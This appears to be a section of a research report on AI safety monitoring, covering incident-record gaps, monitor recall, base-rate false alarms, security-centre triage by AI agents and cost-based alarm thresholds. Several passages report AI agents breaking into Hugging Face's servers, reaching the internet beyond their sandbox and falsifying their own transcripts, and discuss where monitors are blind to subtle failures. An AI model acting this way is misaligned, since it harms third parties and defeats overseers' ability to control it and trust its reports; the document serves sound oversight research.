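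General models also have trouble with unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language models' judgments of whether answers were harmful with human labels on 2,746 examples. Judges that had done well in validation could fail when an attack distorted the answers or when the answers came from a different model. The effect depended on the combination of attack and model, so it is hard to predict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten dedicated safety models and found that the best one on known attacks was not the best on attacks held out from public benchmarks. A developer who picks a monitor by its results on past attacks may therefore pick the wrong one for new attacks.

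These comparisons don't show how a general model would handle a failure that is new to everyone. Hijacked agents and jailbreaks were well-documented problems, and the general models' training data probably covered them. Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident comes closer to a test of this, because the company had not foreseen the incident, and its offline monitor, a prompted language model, would probably have missed it.

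## What incident records leave out

A failure enters an incident file only if somebody notices it, recognises its cause and reports it. Failures that are never recorded tend to differ from those that are, but the estimates in the previous sections treat the file as a fair sample of all the failures that happened.

### From an event to a database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that an incident must meet before it appears in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition.

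The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could have been left out of incident records for several reasons. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Other victims may not notice an intrusion, as happened with the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its own incidents. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but the public learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI disclosed it. Without that link, the attack could not have been used to test OpenAI's monitors, because nobody would have known which transcripts to replay. The transcripts also had to survive intact, and some of the agents had tried to falsify theirs.

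A developer is even less likely to see an incident when other people run its model on their own computers. For this reason, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model, not only the company that built it.

Public databases miss more incidents because they rely mainly on news stories. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of all submissions. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and may count one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart. A search of the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm returned 77 matches for 2025, and three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general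 commentary.

Losses compound from step to step. If 80 percent of dramatic incidents pass each of the six steps, about 26 percent reach the database. If only half of quieter incidents pass each step, fewer than 2 percent do. Dramatic incidents are then about 17 times as likely to appear, although no single step looks badly biased. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour sudden, striking harms to English-speaking individuals. They expect that databases would probably miss, for example, a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

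The failures missing from incident records matter for setting thresholds because they are the smaller ones that might have given warning of a catastrophe. An AI catastrophe that killed many people would almost certainly be recorded.

### When a monitor builds its own test set

Inside a company, people often review only the sessions that the monitor flags. This makes the incident record circular, because it contains mostly what the monitor can already detect.

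Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 harmful sessions. In 800 of them the agent does something obvious, such as deleting files, and the monitor flags 90 percent of these. In the other 200 it does something subtle, such as changing a few figures in a report, and the monitor flags 5 percent. Users separately report 10 percent of each kind.

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
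| Harmful sessions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 720 | 10 | 730 |
| Missed by the monitor but reported by users | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Sessions in the record | 728 | 29 | 757 |
| True recall | 90% | 5% | 73% |
| Recall measured on the record | 99% | 34% | 96% |

The monitor catches 73 percent of the failures but would score 96 percent in a replay test, because the record includes every failure it caught but only the tenth of its misses that users reported. Without those reports, it would score 100 percent no matter how many failures it missed. Subtle failures make up a fifth of the harmful sessions but only 4 percent of the record, so a company that studied the record would see little reason to worry about them.

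The same record can lead the company to reject a better monitor. A replacement might catch 75 percent of obvious failures and 80 percent of subtle ones, independently of what the old monitor catches. Its true recall would be 76 percent, slightly higher than the old monitor's, but it would score about 75 percent on this record, where the old monitor scores 96 percent.

Overestimating recall also lowers the recall-corrected bound on the failure rate. A company that assumed 96 percent recall for subtle failures, when the true figure was 5 percent, would set the bound about 19 times too low.

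Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease went unreported. One of their solutions, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between two independent sources. In the example, users report 100 sessions, and the monitor had flagged 73 of them, which gives the correct recall of 73 percent. The company therefore has to measure recall only on incidents that someone else found. The method fails if the other source has the same blind spot as the monitor. If users noticed only obvious failures, the estimate would be 90 percent instead of 73.

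A company can also read a random sample of the sessions its monitor passed. This needs no second source, but it takes a lot of reading. If the 1,000 harmful sessions were spread among a million, a random sample of 10,000 passed sessions would include only about three of the 270 misses. Filtering the sessions first reduces the reading but brings back the circularity, as in Anthropic's transcript scan, which began by looking for signs of internet access.

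### Separating reporting from exposure and harm

A count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use the system and how often that use causes harm. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, over two periods, to tell whether a system has become more dangerous or is just being used more.

Mengesha and colleagues use the example of Americans who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a reply as harmful if it encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They combined estimates of chatbot use with figures OpenAI had published on the share of its weekly users who have conversations of this kind and how often its models responded badly.

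| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by about two-thirds, while harm per conversation fell by nearly half. By contrast, an automated search of the AI Incident Database counted two cases in 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that described general patterns rather than individual incidents.

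The estimates are rough, mainly because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues found only a 59 percent probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling. Most of the remaining probability went to "unclassifiable". Comparing two periods does, though, largely cancel out any reporting bias that stays the same.

If traffic triples, a circuit breaker that trips on a number of incidents may trip even though each session has become safer. The company may then raise the threshold just as total harm is growing. A threshold on harm per session avoids that mistake but could let total harm rise indefinitely, so a company needs to watch both total harm and harm per session. Neither measure helps with kinds of failure that have not been seen yet, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework will not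 identify new ways in which AI causes harm.

### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could require companies to disclose incidents they would prefer to keep private, but current American laws cover few of these. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

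Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face break-in met all of these conditions. When they wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents falsified parts of their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. The increased risk of catastrophe is harder to show, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

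California officials decided the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, before METR published its findings, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Some limit on which incidents must be reported is reasonable, since a small office could receive more trivial reports than it could handle. But the law requires little more than a date and a short summary, so a wider definition of a reportable incident would add little work for companies. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company may be unable to tell whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it. Yet the duty to report depends on these facts,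 which the report is supposed to help establish.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, finds gaps in Europe too. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the break-in, but the EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must keep, and some legal protection for those that report early and candidly.

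Such protection matters because a duty to report can discourage people from looking. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim note that regulators may also prefer not to invite reports that could make them look bad. They describe how the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, dealt with this by handing its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate them and can promise anonymity. Pilots then have less to fear from admitting mistakes that harmed nobody, which a record of accidents would leave out.

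### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

Better reporting cannot add to the record an event that would have killed everyone who could report it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this gap makes historical estimates of some natural risks too low. In the paper's example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption.

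Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have an eruption, and people survive in 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited worlds, of which 50, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. People who took 9 percent to be the risk would underestimate the true figure, 50 percent, by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited world would have one in its past, whatever the risk, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history could then give no confidence at all.

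They apply the argument to hazards, such as asteroid impacts, that could have wiped out our ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can count asteroids directly, and those asteroids would exist whether or not humans had survived earlier impacts.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that survival is itself evidence of low risk. Suppose the chance of an eruption is either 50 or 10 percent, and people find no eruption in their past. The calculation has two parts:

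| | If the risk is 50% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 55% | 91% |
| Chance of a clean history, given survival | 91% | 99% |
| Chance of both | 50% | 90% |

The second row shows the bias that worried Ćirković and colleagues, since survivors will probably have a clean history whether the risk is high or low. But survival is much more likely if the risk is low. Multiplying the rows gives 50 and 90 percent, the chances of no eruption. The people in the example should therefore draw the same conclusion as someone who had watched the volcano from another planet.

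The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas argues that they may, and has the stronger case. A climber would not live to report that a snow bridge over a deep crevasse had collapsed, but still has good reason to trust the bridge after a hundred safe crossings. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence both support this conclusion.

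In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humans have survived to estimate the risk of natural extinction. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, so they judge that its chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. If the risk were higher, our species would have had less than about a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. They warn that this offers no similar assurance about risks that our ancestors did not face.

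AI is one of those risks, so the philosophical dispute makes little practical difference here. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, four years without a global AI catastrophe would only put the annual risk below about 53 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the models have changed greatly in that time.

Ordinary survivorship bias is a more serious problem for companies. Thomas describes a researcher who looks for centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This isn't evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose only people who had survived. If the researcher had chosen the same people when they were young and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence.

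A company can fairly count its own clean years as evidence of low risk, within the limits of the rule of three. But an insurer or regulator that surveys only the companies that exist today will underestimate the risk if catastrophic failures tend to close companies. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies have a catastrophic AI failure over ten years, and that 90 of those close as a result. A survey of the remaining 910 would find ten catastrophes and put the risk at about 1 percent instead of 10 percent. The surveyor can avoid this error by starting from a list of the companies that existed ten years earlier. A developer can make the same mistake if it withdraws the products that failed worst and then tunes a monitor only on logs from those still in use.

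### How people learn from experience

People can draw the wrong lesson even from an unbiased record. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles for small amounts of money. Half read the odds, while the others pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes as many times as they liked before choosing.

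One choice resembled deciding whether to pay for a safeguard. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The gamble attracted 36 percent of those who had read the odds and 72 percent of those who had learned from samples.

The students drew a median of 15 samples for each choice, and 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This tends to happen in small samples even when the draws are fair. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent outcome, about 390 will see that outcome fewer than the expected two times, and about 320 will see it more than twice.

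Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that they do not. If small samples were the only cause, a company could solve the problem by showing each reviewer the pooled record of all its reviewers. But if people also underweight rare events they have seen, the company would do better to put the estimated risk in writing.

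The size of the effect may not carry over to AI monitors, because a probability of 10 percent is far higher than that of any AI catastrophe and students playing for small sums are not security engineers. Written odds also have a drawback, since the students who read them tended to give rare events too much weight. Still, people who run a monitor learn mostly from experience. They deal with false alarms every week and may never see the failure it exists to catch, so experience will mostly push them towards a higher threshold.

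Near misses can make this problem worse, even though they should help correct it. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers judge a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened, and so feel safer afterwards. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this feeling from the calculated risk, since a manager might accept the same probability of an accident as before but worry less about it.

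*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people make riskier decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less risky ones when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. A developer's severity scale can encourage either view. For example, OpenAI's low-severity grade for the kill command that timed out may have made a near miss look like a success to the staff who read it.

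### What near misses can show about accidents

A company can analyse near misses systematically instead of relying on how people feel about them. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made an early attempt in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If the ratio held, a safety manager could learn about rare disasters from common small accidents, and could prevent the disasters by reducing the small accidents.

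Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records are lost. More importantly, a ratio between two counts doesn't show that they have the same cause. Suppose a factory has 300 slips on wet floors for every explosion. Better flooring might halve the slips without changing the rate of explosions, but a manager who relied on the old ratio would expect explosions to halve too.

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found in 2007 that BP had mistaken its low rate of personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Those injuries came largely from hazards such as falls and had little to do with whether the plant could contain flammable liquids. Injury rates may be a poor guide to deadlier accidents nationally, too. Over the 2000s and 2010s, the rate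 of recorded workplace injuries in the United States fell much faster than the rate of deaths, although some of that difference may come from companies reporting fewer minor injuries.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids Heinrich's assumption by working out how each near miss could have become an accident. In its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate the chance that an event would have led to reactor core damage, given what had already gone wrong. When equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage. An increase of at least one in a million makes the fault a "precursor". In one of the NRC's cases from 2024, an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York leaked oil because a gasket failed.

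As an illustration, suppose a backup generator is out of order for three months. There is a 1 percent chance that the plant loses outside power in that time, a 2 percent chance that the other generators then fail, and a 5 percent chance that the operators cannot restore power before the core overheats. The fault has raised the chance of core damage by about

$$0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

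which is ten times the NRC's threshold. Twenty such faults in a year would add up to a risk of about 1 in 5,000, even if the year passed without an accident. A thousand slips on wet floors would add almost nothing.

An AI developer could treat the events before the July break-in the same way. The responders who found the agents' message board on 27 June could have listed what else had to go wrong before the agents reached another company's servers and estimated how likely each step was. Agents had already reached the internet through the store in May, so few barriers remained, and the estimated probability might have been high enough to justify stopping the run.

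The calculation requires a model of the system that lists its safeguards and estimates how often each one fails. Nuclear engineers have spent decades building such models for plants that change slowly, but AI agents change with every update. Agents may also search for ways past the safeguards, so a developer cannot treat safeguard failures as independent accidents. If agents find a way past the safeguards that the developer's model does not include, the calculation will leave out that risk.

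## Base rates, false alarms and the cost of a miss

Even a developer with a complete record of past failures would have a strong reason to set the threshold high. Harmful actions are so rare that a good monitor can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so it flags 9 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. In general,

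$$\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{harmful actions}}{\text{harmless actions}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

Here the first ratio on the right is about one in a million and the second is 900. Better recall would hardly help, because catching every harmful action would add only one correct alarm a day. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. A company that can't build such a monitor can cut false alarms only by raising the threshold, which means missing more harmful actions.

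### Base-rate neglect and intrusion detection

People often judge how likely something is from the evidence in front of them and ignore how common it is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99 percent of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

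Axelsson applied the point to intrusion detection, the automated search for attacks on computer systems. In the example, a small site with a couple of dozen users logs a million records a day, and two daily intrusions leave traces in ten records each, or 20 in total. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms would be correct. Recall had much less effect on precision. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting recall from 100 to 70 percent would lower precision only from 66 to 58 percent.

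Axelsson reviewed published results for a number of detectors, and several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The anomaly detectors were among the worst. The argument was weakest on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, because nobody had measured it. Axelsson relied instead on studies of people who run power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

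The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alarm look more reassuring than it is. In the company above, an action that raises no alarm has a 99.99999 percent chance of being harmless, but with the monitor switched off, the chance would still be 99.9999 percent.

### How security teams cut the noise

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks, at a University of Illinois research computing centre. Its network monitoring raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, and about 0.01 percent of them related to successful attacks. Automatic blocking eventually dealt with some, but about 13,000 a day may still have needed attention from a team of nine.

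At least 49 percent of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched activity that turned out to be legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people who work in such centres and found the same pattern. One had a customer that sold a type of table whose name resembled a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. A more accurate detector of that command would not fix this, because recognising the alarm as false requires knowing what the customer sells. Alahmadi and colleagues also note an earlier study in which analysts did not regard false positives as a major problem. Loose use of the term "false positive" may explain part of the disagreement.

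The people who write detection rules have strong reasons to limit how many alerts they raise. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 of them at nine organisations for *Alert Alchemy*. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 by how many were false, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One analyst described testing new rules on traffic from large customers. The team assumed a rule was well written if it raised no alerts there, although a rule that could never detect anything would also pass that test.

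When a commercial set of rules raised too many false alarms, one team switched off the rules responsible and accepted the gap in coverage. All 17 also preferred specific rules, which look for an unusual feature of a known attack and so raise few false alarms. But a very specific rule can miss a variant of the same attack. False alarms therefore lead teams both to raise thresholds and to favour rules that fit past incidents more closely.

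Such rules catch repeats. After someone used a stolen account in Illinois to mine cryptocurrency, the team added a rule that later caught another user doing the same. But four of the 11 successful attacks in the period were discovered only through users or other tools, because the network alerts missed them.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with other personal data on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that relies largely on press accounts, describes several warnings. Antivirus software detected suspicious activity on a server around 28 November. A newer system, made by FireEye, raised urgent alerts on 30 November, when the attackers installed software to send the data out, and again when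 they updated it a few days later. The attackers began removing the data on 2 December. Target's officials testified that they did not know about the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

The usual explanation for why nobody acted on Target's malware alert is alarm fatigue, the loss of trust and attention that comes from too many false alarms. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought Target's team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The staff had no figures for how often it did, so this remains a guess. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the warning had already reached people, as a warning also had at OpenAI on 27 June 2026.

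Target's FireEye system could also delete malicious software automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this normal, because most security teams have seen too many false alarms to let a tool interrupt the business on its own.

### Giving the first look to AI

Many teams still receive more alerts than they can handle. In a 2026 survey reported by CIO Dive, organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37 percent of them, although the company that commissioned the survey sells AI agents. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites another survey in which two-thirds of teams could not keep up.

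AI models can help analysts investigate alerts, but a model that closes alerts by itself can dismiss real attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that analysts using a commercial AI tool finished simulated investigations 45 to 61 percent faster and with 22 to 29 percent higher accuracy. Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the networks of a large technology company and found that a language model working alone removed 90 percent of the false alarms it was given, but also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. In the opening example, such a model would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 1,000 a day and the correct ones from 9 to 5 or 6. Precision would rise about sixfold but still be below 1 percent.

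Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. Alerts above a set level of risk went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only when it was highly confident. With Gemini 4 in this role, the whole system found 61 percent of attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day. It found 17 percent of attacks of types left out of the tuning. The restrictions made the model less likely to dismiss attacks that the earlier stages had detected, but they could not help find attacks that those stages had missed.

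Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave 1,247 alerts to AI agents that could search the surrounding logs. Agents organised in each of five common ways missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. They often took an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, when it showed only that one search had found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a second agent challenges each proposed decision and a third requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it to an analyst. This system missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

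Those figures imply that it passed on about 11 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of about 1.1 percent. But 18 percent of the alerts in the test came from attacks. At the Illinois centre's rate of 0.01 percent, the same system would pass on about 110 false alarms for every correct one. The test was also narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules that never fired on harmless activity.

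Small numbers of real attacks weaken other results too. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 97.1 percent of a set of 35 alerts, made up of 30 false alarms and five real attacks. Dismissing every alert would have scored 86 percent. The model caught four of the five attacks, which is compatible with a true recall as low as 34 percent.

### Why people miss rare targets

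Human reviewers have a related weakness called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People became far more likely to miss a target when targets were rare. Researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

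According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten. Some real targets are much rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that only three or four in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. In the opening example, only one in about 1,100 alarms a reviewer sees would be correct. If reviewers missed 40 percent of the correct alarms, the combined recall of monitor and reviewer would be 54 percent instead of 90. The 40 percent figure is only illustrative here, because investigating a log is different from glancing at an image.

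Researchers offer more than one explanation for why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, examine shifts in the searcher's criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. If such shifts explain the misses, a company that lowers its monitor's alarm threshold could find that its reviewers need more evidence before they report a problem.

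The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets, but rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

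### A threshold based on costs

To weigh false alarms against misses, let $C$ be the cost of a false alarm, $L$ the loss from a miss and $p$ the probability that an action is harmful, given what the monitor has observed. An alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, if a correct alarm prevents the whole loss. No alarm has an expected cost of $pL$. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when $pL > (1-p)C$, which rearranges to

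$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If a false alarm costs $50 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs $50,000, the company should raise an alarm whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.1 percent. An average alarm in the opening example has a 0.09 percent chance of being correct, so the company would almost break even. It would spend about $500,000 a day on false alarms to prevent $450,000 of losses.

Now suppose that a small share of misses would each cost $5 billion.

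| Share of misses that cost $5 billion | Expected loss per miss | Alarm when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | $55,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $550,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | 1 in a million |

If the last row is right, a company that estimated $L$ from a record without such a loss would set its threshold a thousand times too high, even if its monitor measured $p$ perfectly. Retraining the monitor to recognise new failures would not solve this problem, because the error is in $L$.

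The company can rule out some of these rows from experience. The monitor in the example misses about one harmful action a day, so the last row implies a $5 billion disaster every 100 days on average. A year without one would have about a 2.5 percent chance. But at 1 in 10,000, the company would expect a disaster every 27 years, and a decade without one would be unsurprising.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company worth $1 billion can't lose $5 billion of its own money. If it counted only its own losses, the threshold in the last row would be about 1 in 200,000, which is five times higher than it should be when everyone's losses are included.

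A company that never writes down $C$ and $L$ still chooses a ratio between them. When Google DeepMind tuned its cyberattack filter, it gave the false alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one request in a million is an attack, a missed attack then counts as much as about 100,000 false alarms. If one in 1,000 is an attack, it counts as much as about 100.

### When the loss is a guess

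At a threshold of one in a million, the average action in the example qualifies for an alarm before the monitor has looked at it. Having people check all 10 million actions would cost $500 million a day, exactly what the company would expect to lose by checking none. Suppose someone makes a larger guess, that each action has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly the world's annual output. The expected loss is then $100 per action, twice the cost of a false alarm, so on this guess the company should stop every action. No realistic record of past incidents could refute the guess, because it implies only about a 0.4 percent chance of disaster in a year.

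Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough imagined loss can outweigh any evidence that it is unlikely. Ord and colleagues set aside the risk from a dropped pencil because it has no plausible mechanism. That argument is less convincing for an agent with access to other companies' servers, because the mechanism is easy to describe and only the probability is a guess.

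A very low threshold can also reduce the number of failures that people catch. Suppose reviewers can investigate 200 alarms a day. If they pick at random from the 10,009 in the example, they will find about one harmful action every five or six days. A higher threshold that caught only 30 percent of harmful actions, with 190 false alarms, would let them investigate every alarm and find three harmful actions a day.

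Reviewers can avoid most of this loss by starting with the highest scores. But then the number of reviewers determines the threshold, and $L$ no longer affects it. If every miss costs the same, the best use of 200 reviews is to check the 200 most suspicious actions, whether a miss costs $50,000 or $50 million. The cost of a miss matters when the company decides how many reviewers to hire, or when some actions could do far more damage than others.

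### Three rules for unknown losses

Minimising expected cost is only one way to choose a threshold. Suppose a company does not know whether its agents will attempt something this year that would cost $5 billion. Its current high threshold would miss the attempt, while a lower threshold with more reviewers would have a 10 percent chance of missing it. The table gives expected costs for the year in millions of dollars.

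| | No attempt | Attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the high threshold | 1 | 5,001 |
| Lower it and hire reviewers | 20 | 520 |
| Shut the agents down | 300 | 300 |

To minimise expected cost, the company needs to estimate the probability of the attempt. Keeping the high threshold is cheapest if that probability is below about 0.4 percent, and the lower threshold is cheapest from there up to 56 percent.

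The minimax regret rule chooses between options without using probabilities. The regret of an option is how much more it costs than the best option would have cost in the same situation, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Keeping the high threshold could cost $4,701 million more than shutting down, and lowering it could cost $220 million more than shutting down. Shutting down could cost $299 million more than keeping the high threshold. The smallest of these regrets is $220 million, so the rule favours lowering the threshold.

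A third approach is to cap the probability of catastrophe, for example at 1 in 1,000 a year, and choose the cheapest option that meets the cap. The three rules can disagree:

| Rule | Attempt has a 0.3% chance | Attempt has a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Keep the high threshold | Lower it |
| Minimax regret | Lower it | Lower it |
| Cap of 1 in 1,000 | Lower it | Shut down |

Minimax regret is even more sensitive to guesses about vast losses, though it looks attractive when nobody can estimate the probability. If the possible loss were $6 billion instead of $5 billion, shutting down would minimise the maximum regret, even if the chance of an attempt were one in a trillion.

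A cap avoids this because the exact size of the loss no longer matters once everyone agrees that it is unacceptable. It also lets a company ignore a sufficiently remote possibility. But the company still has to estimate a probability, and under commercial pressure it could meet the cap by lowering its estimate. The risks allowed under separate caps also add up. If 1,000 companies each ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe every year, the world could expect about one catastrophe a year. For losses that no company could repay, a cap is still the most defensible of the three, if someone other than the company checks the estimate. Expected cost works well for ordinary losses, where there are enough past cases to estimate both $p$ and $L$.

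### Staged review and thresholds by severity

Much of the conflict arises because a person has to check each alarm. If a language model can do this instead, reducing the cost of a false alarm from $50 to $0.10, it is worth checking every action when the expected loss per miss is $50 million. Checking them all would cost $1 million a day instead of $500 million.

A chain of checks can be cheaper still. In the following example, the filter and the language model each catch 95 percent of the harmful actions that reach them and wrongly pass on 1 percent of the harmless ones. The investigating agent catches 90 percent and wrongly passes on 5 percent.

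| Stage | Actions checked per day | Harmful ones among them | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 10 million | 10 | Very low |
| Language model, $0.10 each | 100,000 | 9.5 | $10,000 |
| Investigating agent, $2 each | 1,000 | 9.0 | $2,000 |
| Person, $50 each | 58 | 8.1 | $2,900 |

About one in seven of the actions people review is now harmful, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm there costs only 10 cents. OpenAI's chain of internal monitors has a similar structure.

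These figures hold only if the stages' mistakes are independent. Each stage can also miss real failures. If the language model dismissed 40 percent of them, within the range Canale found, the chain's recall would fall from 81 to 51 percent. Tsegai and colleagues' results suggest requiring more evidence to close an alarm than to pass it on.

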